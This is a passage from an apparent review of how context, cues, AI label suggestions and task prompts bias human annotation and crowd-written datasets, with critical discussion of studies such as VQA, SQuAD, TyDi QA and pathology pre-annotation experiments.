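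Judgements of search relevance have also shown a pull towards earlier judgements. *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz, 2015) reports strong evidence of anchoring both in assessors' judgements and in the behaviour of search engine users. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), a later study of large-scale labelling, found anchoring alongside effects of fatigue, task switching, time of day and day of the week. An annotator who is stricter on Monday mornings will produce similar labels within that session, so an analyst may need to adjust for the session as well as the person.

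### Annotators who change during a project

Annotators can also repeat labels because they have stopped paying attention. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, tracked three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Over the seven main batches, agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 to 0.60. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as "autopilot", in which annotators repeat a label without much thought. Such repetition would produce a positive b1 even if the content of the previous tweet had no influence.

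The runs themselves are weak evidence of autopilot. About 15% of the tweets in the final dataset are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If labels in these proportions came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6 tweets, not far below the later figures. Runs would also get longer if the later batches contained more tweets of one kind. A regression that included the tweets' true labels could check this.

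Annotators' understanding of the labels can change too. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people look for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again. On average, they kept 65% of their original technique labels. They kept "flattery" 74.5% of the time, but "liking", which is harder to define, 40.8%.

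The total number of technique labels fell only from 1,821 to 1,816, so a check on the overall rate would not have revealed these changes. By the end, annotators worked faster and felt more confident, but also found the work more demanding, so learning and fatigue may have occurred together. Some of the changed labels must be ordinary inconsistency, but Markiewicz and colleagues also found that annotators tended to replace "liking" with a more specific technique. When annotators gradually revise a category like this, labels from the same week will resemble each other more than labels from different weeks. An analyst could mistake this resemblance for the influence of one dialogue on the next.

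Repeating items without telling the annotators is a direct way to measure such changes. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of stock phrasing in research papers, did this with two annotators who could label a passage "annoying". The two annotators gave the same label as before to 61 and 67 of 80 repeated items. One annotator used "annoying" for 5.6% of items from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. A single trend line through the whole project would have made this jump between days look like a gradual rise.

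Annotators sometimes notice that earlier items influenced their labels. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 texts, most of which the annotators had originally disagreed on. In an interview afterwards, one said that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity without meaning to. They thought they had then scored the next texts as more objective than they would have after a series of objective ones.

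The annotator is describing contrast, whereas Mathur and colleagues found a positive link in translation scoring, which also used a continuous scale. But this is one person's impression, and people are often wrong about what influenced their judgements. The two annotators' old and new scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42, which could reflect an effect of context, uncertainty about difficult texts, or both. Gailit and colleagues gave each annotator the texts in a different random order, so they could test the annotator's account by checking whether scores fell after texts that the other annotators had found subjective.

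## Experiments on context, cues and suggested labels

When an earlier tweet in a batch influences the next label, it usually does so by accident. Organisers also deliberately show annotators extra information, such as the rest of a conversation, a note about who wrote a tweet, the name of an object to look for, or a label proposed by a model. This information can help annotators choose the right label, but it can also mislead them all in the same direction, because everyone who labels the item normally sees it.

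### Speech in its original order

"I suppose that's fine" can sound cheerful or resigned, depending on what the speaker said before it. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) tested how much a speaker's earlier sentences change emotion labels. They recorded 28 people talking about topics such as their greatest accomplishment or an embarrassing moment, and cut the recordings into 2,574 clips of about 12 seconds.

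Mechanical Turk workers rated each clip for activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive). In one condition, they heard clips from all the speakers in random order. In the other, they heard all the clips from one monologue in order (about ten on average) before starting another. Eight workers rated each clip, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

The speakers had rated their own emotions after each monologue. Annotators' ratings were slightly closer to these self-reports when the clips were in their original order than when the order was random. For valence, the average gap was 1.20 points with random order and between 1.12 and 1.14 with the original order. For activation, the gap narrowed from 2.03 to 1.96 in recordings made during exams, and from 1.82 to 1.67 in recordings made afterwards.

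Assimilation could produce this result even if workers understood the speakers no better. Each speaker gave one self-report for a whole monologue, but workers rated every clip. Suppose a speaker rates a monologue 6 for valence, and workers who hear its three clips separately rate them 4, 6 and 8. The ratings differ from the self-report by an average of 1.33 points. If hearing the clips in order pulls the ratings towards one another, they might become 5, 6 and 7. The average difference drops to 0.67, even if 4, 6 and 8 described the clips better. Comparing each self-report with the average rating for the whole monologue would help test for this, because this smoothing leaves the average at 6.

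Self-reports are also only a rough standard for judging observers' labels. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) compares outside observers' labels with speakers' own ratings in this dataset and in another one. In the second dataset, speakers watched their recordings and rated each segment separately. Observers matched the speakers better there, but agreement was only 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence, where 1 is perfect.

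Workers agreed with each other slightly less when they heard the clips in order than when they heard them in random order. This is surprising, because they had all heard the same earlier clips, and a shared influence should raise agreement. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that context affects people differently. An organiser who judged the two methods by agreement alone would have chosen random order, even though its labels were further from the speakers' own labels.

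The researchers also trained models to predict the ratings from single clips. For valence, the typical error was smaller with random-order ratings (1.13) than with in-order ratings (1.20). For activation, it was smaller with in-order ratings (0.91 against 1.00), but not significantly. According to the paper's summary, random-order labels are the easiest to predict, but this holds only for valence.

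Even for valence, the lower error on the random-order ratings may be because those ratings varied less, which leaves less room for error. Their standard deviation was 0.95, against 1.00 for the in-order ratings. For activation, the in-order ratings varied less (0.81 against 0.91). Dividing each error by the matching standard deviation gives ratios that are about the same for both orders, at 1.2 for valence and 1.1 for activation. If the errors and standard deviations are on the same scale, a ratio above 1 also means that always guessing the average rating would have worked better than these models.

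When the models also received the four previous clips as context, their error for activation fell by 10.5% with in-order ratings but only 4.4% with random-order ones. This suggests that workers who heard the clips in order based their activation ratings partly on the earlier clips. For valence, the error fell by about 8% with either set of ratings.

Context can therefore be useful information or a source of error, depending partly on what the model will receive. If the model processes whole conversations, it can use the speaker's previous sentence, so annotators should probably hear that sentence too. If it receives only isolated clips, its input won't include the context that led annotators to label two similar clips differently. Playing the clips in random order does not isolate them for annotators, who still hear a different speaker's sentence before each one. That sentence can influence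 the rating but provides no information about how the next speaker feels.

### Who wrote the tweet

The same words can be an insult from one person and a friendly greeting from another. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used dataset of about 25,000 tweets. They found a correlation of 0.42 between the label "offensive" and African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. They suspected that annotators who ignored the dialect were mistaking harmless expressions for abuse.

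To test this, they asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. A control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. A second group of 143 also saw the dialect a model had detected, and a third group of 81 saw the tweet with the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Each tweet received five labels in each condition. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

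| What workers saw | Offensive to me | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Sap and colleagues counted each "maybe" as half a "yes". They found that both cues significantly reduced ratings of offensiveness to anyone, but only the cue about race significantly reduced ratings of offensiveness to the workers themselves.

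Sap and colleagues call their method "dialect and race priming", but it was much more explicit than priming usually is. Workers read in the instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and that knowing the dialect or the author's identity was therefore useful. In the race condition, the worked examples included two tweets by Black authors that contained such words, both marked as not toxic. Workers may simply have followed these instructions. Giving one group only the explanation and another only the cue would help separate their effects.

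The drop may have other causes. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that workers may not have wanted to seem prejudiced. They report this comparison only for tweets in African American English, which does not rule out that the instructions made workers more lenient towards every tweet.

In Payne's experiment with faces and guns, the face was unrelated to the object that followed, so any influence it had was an error. An author's identity, however, can change what a word means. Annotators who aren't told it have to rely on their own assumptions about the author, which may be wrong. But the model's estimate can be wrong too, and a mistaken cue might lead workers to excuse real abuse. Labels from people who speak the dialect would help show whether the lower ratings were more accurate. Without such a check, the experiment shows only that the cues and instructions changed the labels.

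### Asking about a named object

Organisers can also influence labels through the question they ask. ImageNet, an influential image-recognition dataset, has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. Its creators searched the web for the name of each class, such as "Scotch terrier". Workers then saw the name above a grid of the results and selected the pictures that contained the object. They did not know what the other classes were, so a picture from this search could only be labelled a Scotch terrier or left out.

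In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) tested how workers would have responded to other suggested labels. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they combined the original label with the top predictions of ten models, which gave about 14 labels per picture. They then asked workers about each label separately, in the same way ImageNet's creators had. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted another label at least as often as the original. They often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, even for a picture that seemed to show only one object.

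New workers then saw the most popular labels for each picture side by side. They chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one. When they could see the alternatives, workers chose far fewer labels for the main object. Tsipras and colleagues describe the original yes-or-no question as "somewhat leading".

Many of the extra labels were not mistakes. More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from at least two classes, and some classes overlap, such as "laptop computer" and "notebook computer". ImageNet also has 24 breeds of terrier, which most people can't tell apart. The second task would have produced somewhat fewer labels anyway, because each worker could choose only one per object.

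Workers did not have to name the object themselves in either task, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of seeing a name. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could ask one group "Is there a Scotch terrier?" and let another group type whatever they saw. Even this comparison might not show whether the name changed what people saw or only what they were willing to accept. The laboratory experiments on objects in scenes have the same problem.

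The question workers are asked affects the dataset's labels. Suppose 80% of workers would accept "Scotch terrier" for a picture of a small dog, and 80% would accept "toy terrier" for the same picture. The picture's label then depends on which name the organisers happened to search for.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also describes a bias towards confirming a proposed class. It attributes the bias to the fact that most proposals are clearly right, so annotators settle into a rhythm or lose focus. To correct for it, the researchers assume that people are somewhat too ready to accept any proposal:

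corrected belief = (acceptance rate − δ) / (1* − δ)

Here δ is the acceptance rate expected even when the proposed label is wrong, and 1* is a number just below 1 that allows for misclicks. If 73% of annotators accept "dog" and δ is 10%, the corrected figure is about 70%, treating 1* as 1. The correction works best if the pressure to agree is the same for every picture, but the ImageNet results suggest that it varies, since annotators accept a wrong name much more readily when it belongs to a similar breed than when it belongs to a different animal.

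### Planted errors in microscope images

Pre-annotation ideally saves annotators time because they only have to correct the model's mistakes. In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) deliberately added errors to the pre-annotations and measured how many the annotators left uncorrected.

Ten pathology experts labelled cells in microscope images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, by correcting labels already on the images. One task was to identify cell types, which look clearly different, in fluid from horses' lungs. Another was to grade cells for signs of bleeding in the lungs, with no sharp line between one grade and the next. The third was to find dividing cells in tumours from dogs. These cells are rare, and experts often disagree about them.

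The researchers created the suggestions by adding errors to the reference labels. In the tumour images, they removed the marks from 149 dividing cells, a fifth of the total, and put marks on 149 cells that were not dividing. The experts knew that a computer had generated the labels but not that some were deliberately wrong. The table compares how often they corrected an error with how often they had judged the same cells correctly unaided.

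| Planted error | Corrected, with suggestions | Correct, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cells: wrong type | 78% | 86% |
| Lung cells: mark removed | 78% | 84% |
| Bleeding: wrong grade | 57% | 59% |
| Bleeding: mark removed | 10% | 28% |
| Dividing cells: mark removed, easy to spot | 41% | 66% |
| Dividing cells: mark removed, hard to spot | 18% | 26% |
| Dividing cells: false mark, easy to reject | 29% | 86% |
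| Dividing cells: false mark, hard to reject | 16% | 74% |

The false marks were by far the most persistent, perhaps partly because experts tended to leave an image as they found it. Doing nothing left these cells correctly unmarked in the unaided task, but it left a false mark in place when one was already there.

That can't explain the errors on cells whose marks had been removed, because the experts had to add a mark in both conditions. They marked 66% of the easiest of these cells unaided, but only 41% when most of the other cells were already marked. They may have searched less carefully once an image looked finished.

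The suggestions still made the labels better overall. For dividing cells, agreement with the reference labels rose from a score of 0.43 to 0.70, and experts spent 111 seconds on each image instead of 338. Agreement also rose in the other two tasks. The size of the improvement depends on the set-up, though. Four in five of the suggested dividing cells were right, because the researchers had started from the reference labels, so an expert who accepted every suggestion without looking would have agreed with the reference quite well. Practice may also have helped, since everyone did the unaided task first.

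### German tweets about Covid-19

Students who labelled tweets rejected many of the labels suggested to them, although the microscopy results might imply that annotators seldom do so. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 social science students to sort tweets by the view each expressed of government measures against the pandemic. The categories were "support", "refute", "comment" for tweets that took no side, and "unrelated".

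One group of seven students saw no suggested labels. Another saw suggestions from a fixed model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. The third saw suggestions that initially came from the same model, which then learned from each student's own labels. On 60 tweets with expert labels, the group without suggestions was right 71% of the time, and its agreement (kappa) was 0.48. Accuracy was 91% and kappa 0.78 with the fixed model, and 83% and 0.65 with the updated model.

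These 60 tweets came from the 200 the researchers had used to develop the model, so the fixed model's suggestions matched the expert label on 97% of them. On tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. Because only about two of the 60 suggestions were wrong, the comparison shows that students benefit from good suggestions but gives almost no evidence of how they handle bad ones.

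The students with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not come to trust it more. They changed 99 suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated". One typical tweet was about the "special protective measures" of the fashion model Naomi Campbell, who had travelled in a protective suit. The wording had presumably misled the labelling model, but any reader could see that the tweet wasn't about government policy. Such a mistake is much easier to spot than a wrong label on a blurred cell that may be dividing.

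Tilman Beck and colleagues conclude that the students remained critical of the suggestions. The students' corrections support this, but the new tweets had no expert labels, so nobody knows how many wrong suggestions the students accepted. Students with the fixed model labelled 41.5% of the new tweets "comment", compared with 34.6% in the group without suggestions, and used "unrelated" less. Judging by the corrections, the model's most common mistake was to suggest "comment" for unrelated tweets, so students may have missed some of these mistakes. Alternatively, they may have learned the experts' broader idea of a comment from the suggestions, since the experts had used that label for 44.5% of their tweets.

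### The effort of correcting a suggestion

Annotators may also accept a wrong suggestion because correcting it takes work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people, who checked greenhouse gas figures in tables from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a figure "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

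Everyone checked ten tables, and the researchers varied three things at random:

- Half the participants had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

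The results come from the last seven tables, where four of the seven suggestions were wrong for every participant. Accepting every suggestion would have given 43% accuracy, and rejecting every suggestion would have given 57%.

People who had to type the right figure when they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work made people less willing to object, and looking for a better figure may have shown some of them that the suggestion was right.

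The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to the next seven answers. That is evidence against a strong, lasting effect of first impressions, although people who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. The bonus made no meaningful difference either.

People with more favourable attitudes towards AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. The researchers measured these attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, and fewer than half the participants took it. They could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people might explain the link.

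Participants' ability to catch errors depended heavily on what they knew. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. They also rejected correct suggestions that looked wrong, so blind trust in AI does not explain the results well. In one table, only 21% answered correctly, and the rest rejected a figure that was right under a rule few of them would have known.

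The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The results for effort and attitudes fit that description. But every participant saw suggestions, and all the suggestions were presented as coming from AI. The experiment therefore can't show how many errors people would have made without suggestions, or whether they would have trusted a human colleague's suggestions less. Even when no AI is involved, survey respondents give fewer answers that lead to extra questions.

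### Suggestions for subjective labels

In subjective tasks, several labels may be reasonable, so annotators have less reason to reject a suggestion than when they check a fact, such as an emissions figure. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025). The main task used 200 extracts from conversations in New York about vaccines and life during Covid-19. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "getting back to normal", and could give an extract more than one. Five people labelled each extract, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

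One group saw no suggestions. Two others saw a list of labels from the language model GPT-4 below the text, and only one of these learned that the list came from AI. In a fourth group, the interface had already highlighted the suggested labels.

Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

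Without suggestions, annotators found only four extracts in which someone had based a decision about vaccination on data, but they found 19 when they could see GPT-4's list of suggestions. A researcher could draw quite different conclusions about people's motives from the two sets of labels.

The suggested labels also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. In a repeat with Llama 3.1, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

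Anchoring is one explanation for these results, but the suggestions may also have reminded people of labels they would have overlooked, which could happen often with 20 labels to consider for every extract. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring speakers' characteristics from text, showed annotators a model's labels only after they had made their own first judgement. The model's labels included some that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for someone who had said in Italian, "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

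The scores of 0.79 could mean that each model's suggestions pulled annotators towards its own answers, or that the suggestions only reminded them of good labels. GPT-4 and Llama's agreement of 0.62 with each other doesn't settle the question, because two models that matched the same correct labels at 0.79 and made unrelated mistakes would also agree at roughly 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.62. A better test would score GPT-4 against the labels of people who had seen Llama's suggestions. If suggestions only reminded people of good labels, GPT-4 should score almost as well there. Another test would show annotators deliberately bad suggestions, which they should reject if they only needed reminding.

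Organisers cannot treat the higher agreement as a sign of quality until they know which explanation is right. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a method of quality control for labels from people and AI, warns that methods which assume independent judgements can mistake a shared bias for strong evidence. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they work independently and all say "yes", the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If all three accepted the same suggestion, which is right 80% of the time, the odds are only 4 to 1.

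### Answers before and after a suggestion

Most of these experiments compare groups, so they can't show which individual answers a suggestion changed. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) recorded each participant's answer before and after showing them a model's diagnosis. The participants were 51 Hungarian high-school students looking for signs of arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. The model was wrong about 30% of the time, judged by the dataset's labels.

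Students changed 243 of their 2,550 answers. By the dataset's labels, 184 of these changes corrected a mistake and 59 made a right answer wrong, which raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The apparent benefit depends heavily on whether those labels are right.

One radiologist and two trainees therefore judged the same X-rays without seeing the existing labels. They placed 23 of the 50 in a borderline grade, neither clearly healthy nor clearly arthritic. Most of the apparent benefit came from these images, where 116 changes moved towards the dataset's label and 26 moved away. On the 27 clearer images, 61 changes were improvements and 40 were mistakes when compared with the panel's labels, a gain of only 1.5 points.

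The students also changed their minds more often about borderline images (12% of cases) than about clearer ones (7%). This fits the laboratory evidence that people rely more on outside cues when they can't tell what they are looking at. On borderline images, the model mostly moved students towards the way its training data had been labelled, and this counted as greater accuracy in the experiment.

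The panel's labels are also uncertain, and Baltay and colleagues present them as a competing standard rather than a better one. Panel members often disagreed before they discussed the images, with a kappa of only 0.18 on the full five-grade scale. Their grades were also higher on average than those in the dataset.

The number of changed answers may also understate the influence of ordinary pre-annotation, where annotators see the suggestion before they choose an answer. These students had already answered, and some may have been reluctant to change their minds.

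## Datasets in which the prompt shaped what people wrote

For some datasets, people write the items themselves, such as questions about a photograph or descriptions of a restaurant, instead of choosing from labels supplied to them. What they see first can affect their wording and their choice of subject, much as workers in Newell and Ruths's experiments wrote "food" less often when they thought the study was about food. Even if every question in such a dataset is sensible and every answer is right, the dataset can be so lopsided that a model scores well without learning the task.

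Since about 2015, researchers have written about prompts shaping what people write for datasets, mostly after comparing one dataset with its successor. The two datasets tend to differ in their workers, instructions and subject matter as well as in what the writers saw, so these comparisons can't show how much of the difference is due to priming. Comparison groups like those in Newell and Ruths's experiments would help separate the effect of priming, but few dataset projects had them.

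### Questions about photographs

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images to train and test models that answer questions about pictures. The people who wrote the questions could see the picture, so they were unlikely to ask about a clock tower unless it showed one. As a result, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, as *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports. For questions beginning "Do you see a", a program could score 87% by always answering "yes", without using the picture or the rest of the question.

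Researchers call this "visual priming bias". The name suggests an unintended influence, but asking about what is in a picture is also a sensible way to do the task. The bias also doesn't explain every shortcut in the dataset. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", which probably reflects the choice of photographs more than the question writers' behaviour.

In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) made an early repair to the part of the dataset that uses clip-art scenes. They showed workers a scene with a yes-or-no question and asked them to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer changed. If the question was whether a cloud covered the sun, for example, a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers could not change the answer for about 6% of the test questions. One of these needed rain, which the clip-art library did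 not include.

Photographs are much harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues had workers look for a second photograph. Each worker saw a question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. If the question was "Is there a clock in the room?" and the original showed one, the new photograph might show a similar room without one. With both in the dataset, a program that always answers "yes" gets one right and one wrong.

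The repair was incomplete. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, for example when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9%, the most common answer to the new picture was the same as the old one. Even so, the score of a model that read only the question fell from 48.2% on the original dataset to 41.4% on the balanced one, and that of the best model that also used the picture fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. These drops don't measure priming alone, because pairing the pictures also weakens shortcuts such as guessing "tennis". The pairing also leaves the questions unchanged, so they are still about things that occurred to someone looking at a picture.

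*Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) hid the picture from the person asking questions. One worker read a one-line caption and asked questions to imagine the scene better, and another, who could see the picture, answered. Only 47% of the yes-or-no answers were "yes", compared with 61% in VQA by the same researchers' count, as one would expect if seeing the picture had biased VQA's questions towards "yes" answers. But the tasks also differed, because VQA had asked workers to stump a smart robot, which encourages questions about odd details, while these workers were holding a conversation. In a pilot, the questioner saw a heavily blurred picture instead of a caption, and this prompted questions about the blurred shapes, such as "What is the pink patch at the bottom right?"

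Naik, Potts and Kreiss (2023), in *Context-VQA*, did include a comparison group. All their participants read a description of a picture and the kind of website it came from, and half also saw the picture. Everyone suggested questions that a person with only the description would ask. The website made more difference when participants couldn't see the picture. For example, they asked more "who" questions about pictures from social media and news sites. This is good evidence that seeing a picture changes what people ask. But Naik and colleagues don't report how often the answer was "yes" in each group, so their results don't test the original claim about visual priming.

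Test designers now also worry about how a question's wording affects a model's answer, so the benchmark in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) avoids naming objects.

### Questions about a passage

People who write questions about a text can reuse its wording. Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The bridge collapsed in 1907 because its engineers had underestimated the load." Someone who has just read it might ask, "Why did the bridge collapse in 1907?" A program can find the answer by picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Matching words would be much less useful if the question came from someone who had only heard of the accident, who might ask what the designers got wrong.

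For the reading test described in *SQuAD* (2016), workers read a paragraph and wrote up to five questions about it. To prevent copying, the organisers reminded them at every paragraph to use their own words and disabled copy and paste. Even so, *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports a word overlap of 53% between the questions and their passages, against 46% for another reading test, OneStopQA. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a question about a bridge has to mention the bridge. But Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, call the overlap in SQuAD "artificially large" and attribute it to showing writers the evidence for the answer.

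Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) designed *TyDi QA*, a dataset of 204,000 question-and-answer pairs in 11 languages, to avoid this kind of priming. Question writers saw only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked questions that they wanted answered and that the text did not answer. The questions could be only loosely related to the prompt. For example, someone who read that an apple is a fruit might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then searched Wikipedia for each question, and annotators looked for the answer in the top result.

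To check the result, Clark and colleagues counted the words that each question shared with the 200 characters around its answer, ignoring the 100 most common words. Their English questions shared an average of 0.38 words, compared with 0.91 for MLQA and 1.52 for XQuAD, whose English questions come from SQuAD. The question writers for both of those datasets had seen the answers. The gap was also large in Arabic and Russian, but translation may have contributed there, since XQuAD's translators saw each question and passage together and could match their wording.

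Even the English comparison lacks a proper control, because the datasets cover different articles and a longer question has more words that could also appear in the passage. But using a search engine probably makes the gap look smaller, since a search tends to find articles that contain the question's words. A cleaner test would show half the writers the full passage and the other half only the opening characters, then compare their questions about the same articles.

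The short prompts still had some influence on what people wrote. In a sample of 100 questions, each shared one or two words with its prompt, usually a name or another word of interest. Clark and colleagues left the prompts out of the finished dataset, so a model can't use them, but the prompts probably still steered people towards certain subjects.

When annotators write questions before seeing the answer, the article may not contain one. Annotators found a passage that answered the question for 76% of the Arabic questions but only 24% of the Swahili ones. Lee and colleagues add that when annotators rely on a search tool to find answers, the dataset can favour whatever the tool finds, though they consider this less of a problem than questions full of hints.

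Later projects have kept the method or changed the passages instead. Riley, Shakeri and colleagues used 150-character prompts in *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025) to collect 28,197 questions in 10 language varieties of western Asia and northern Africa. Annotators found no answer in the article for 83% of the Tajik questions, which Riley and colleagues attribute mainly to the small size of some Wikipedias. The dataset in *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) uses passages built from hints that describe the answer without naming it, and has a reported question-passage overlap of only 0.02.

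These checks are still needed when language models replace human writers. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write questions from passages. It requests a rewrite if the word overlap exceeds 0.5, and a second check looks for distinctive wording taken from the passage.

### Examples in the instructions

Workers can also imitate the examples in their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 language datasets, most of them collections of questions. They found the most common word pattern in each set of examples and checked how often workers had used it. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples, 59% of the training items and 62% of the test items. In a task about how long events last, all three examples contained "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' test questions,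 although workers could have asked "What is the duration of" or "For how much time" instead.

These averages overstate the evidence for imitation, because some of the patterns are ordinary English. In the DuoRC dataset, for example, the pattern covers questions that begin with "what", "who" or "how" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which would be common whatever the instructions contained. In ROPES, the pattern appeared in 43% of the examples in the instructions, 74% of the training questions and 21% of the test questions, so something other than the examples must have affected how often people used it.

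Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, from instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without them. For a task whose examples often asked "What is the name", that phrase appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. The students also used about twice as many different patterns without examples. These results support the idea that writers imitate the examples, although "how long" was common even without them. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few students, and Parmar and colleagues don't say whether the same students wrote both sets.

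A shared pattern can make a model look better than it is. Parmar and colleagues trained models on complete datasets and compared their F1 scores on test questions with and without the pattern. Smaller models averaged 56.4 with it and 52.4 without it over seven datasets. Larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4 over six. Results for DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers, suggest that such gaps can come from the training data rather than from the pattern questions being easier. A model trained only on DROP's pattern questions scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. After training on both kinds, it scored 76.0 and 78.9.

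Organisers have good reason to keep examples, though. *QASC* (2019), a set of science questions, got poor work from an early version of its task with a simple checklist. Quality became more consistent after the team added many examples, but the team also introduced instant feedback and merged two tasks into one, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement.

Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, tested the effect of examples more directly by having workers reword the same 20 sentences under different conditions, with 200 paraphrases in each. Workers didn't learn which version they had until they accepted the task, and nobody could take part twice. With the standard examples, which changed both the words and the structure of a sentence, 74% of the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and they scored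 68 out of 100 on a measure of new wording. When the examples only swapped words, 90% kept the meaning but the score for new wording fell to 55. Workers seem to have copied the kind of change they saw.

Without examples, the score for new wording was 63, slightly lower than with the standard examples. This differs from what Parmar and colleagues found, possibly because Jiang's workers always had a sentence to stay close to, while the students had to invent their questions. For organisers who want varied writing, the choice of examples may matter more than whether to give any. Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random selection from a large pool, so that workers who imitate their examples don't all write alike.

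### Prompts without words

In paraphrasing tasks, the sentence to be reworded acts as a prompt. Workers who rephrased template questions for *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (2021) introduced slightly fewer than half the words in their versions. Jiang and colleagues got more variety by sometimes giving workers another worker's paraphrase instead of the original. This raised the score for new wording from 68 to 74, but the share of correct paraphrases fell from 74% to 68%, as mistakes could pass from one worker to the next.

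Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data*, collected descriptions of restaurants and pubs to train systems that turn facts into sentences. They showed one group of workers the facts as a list, with entries such as "priceRange [cheap]", and showed another group icons on a map, with most of the words removed. A worker who reads "child-friendly" is likely to repeat it, whereas one who sees a picture of a child may write "good for kids".

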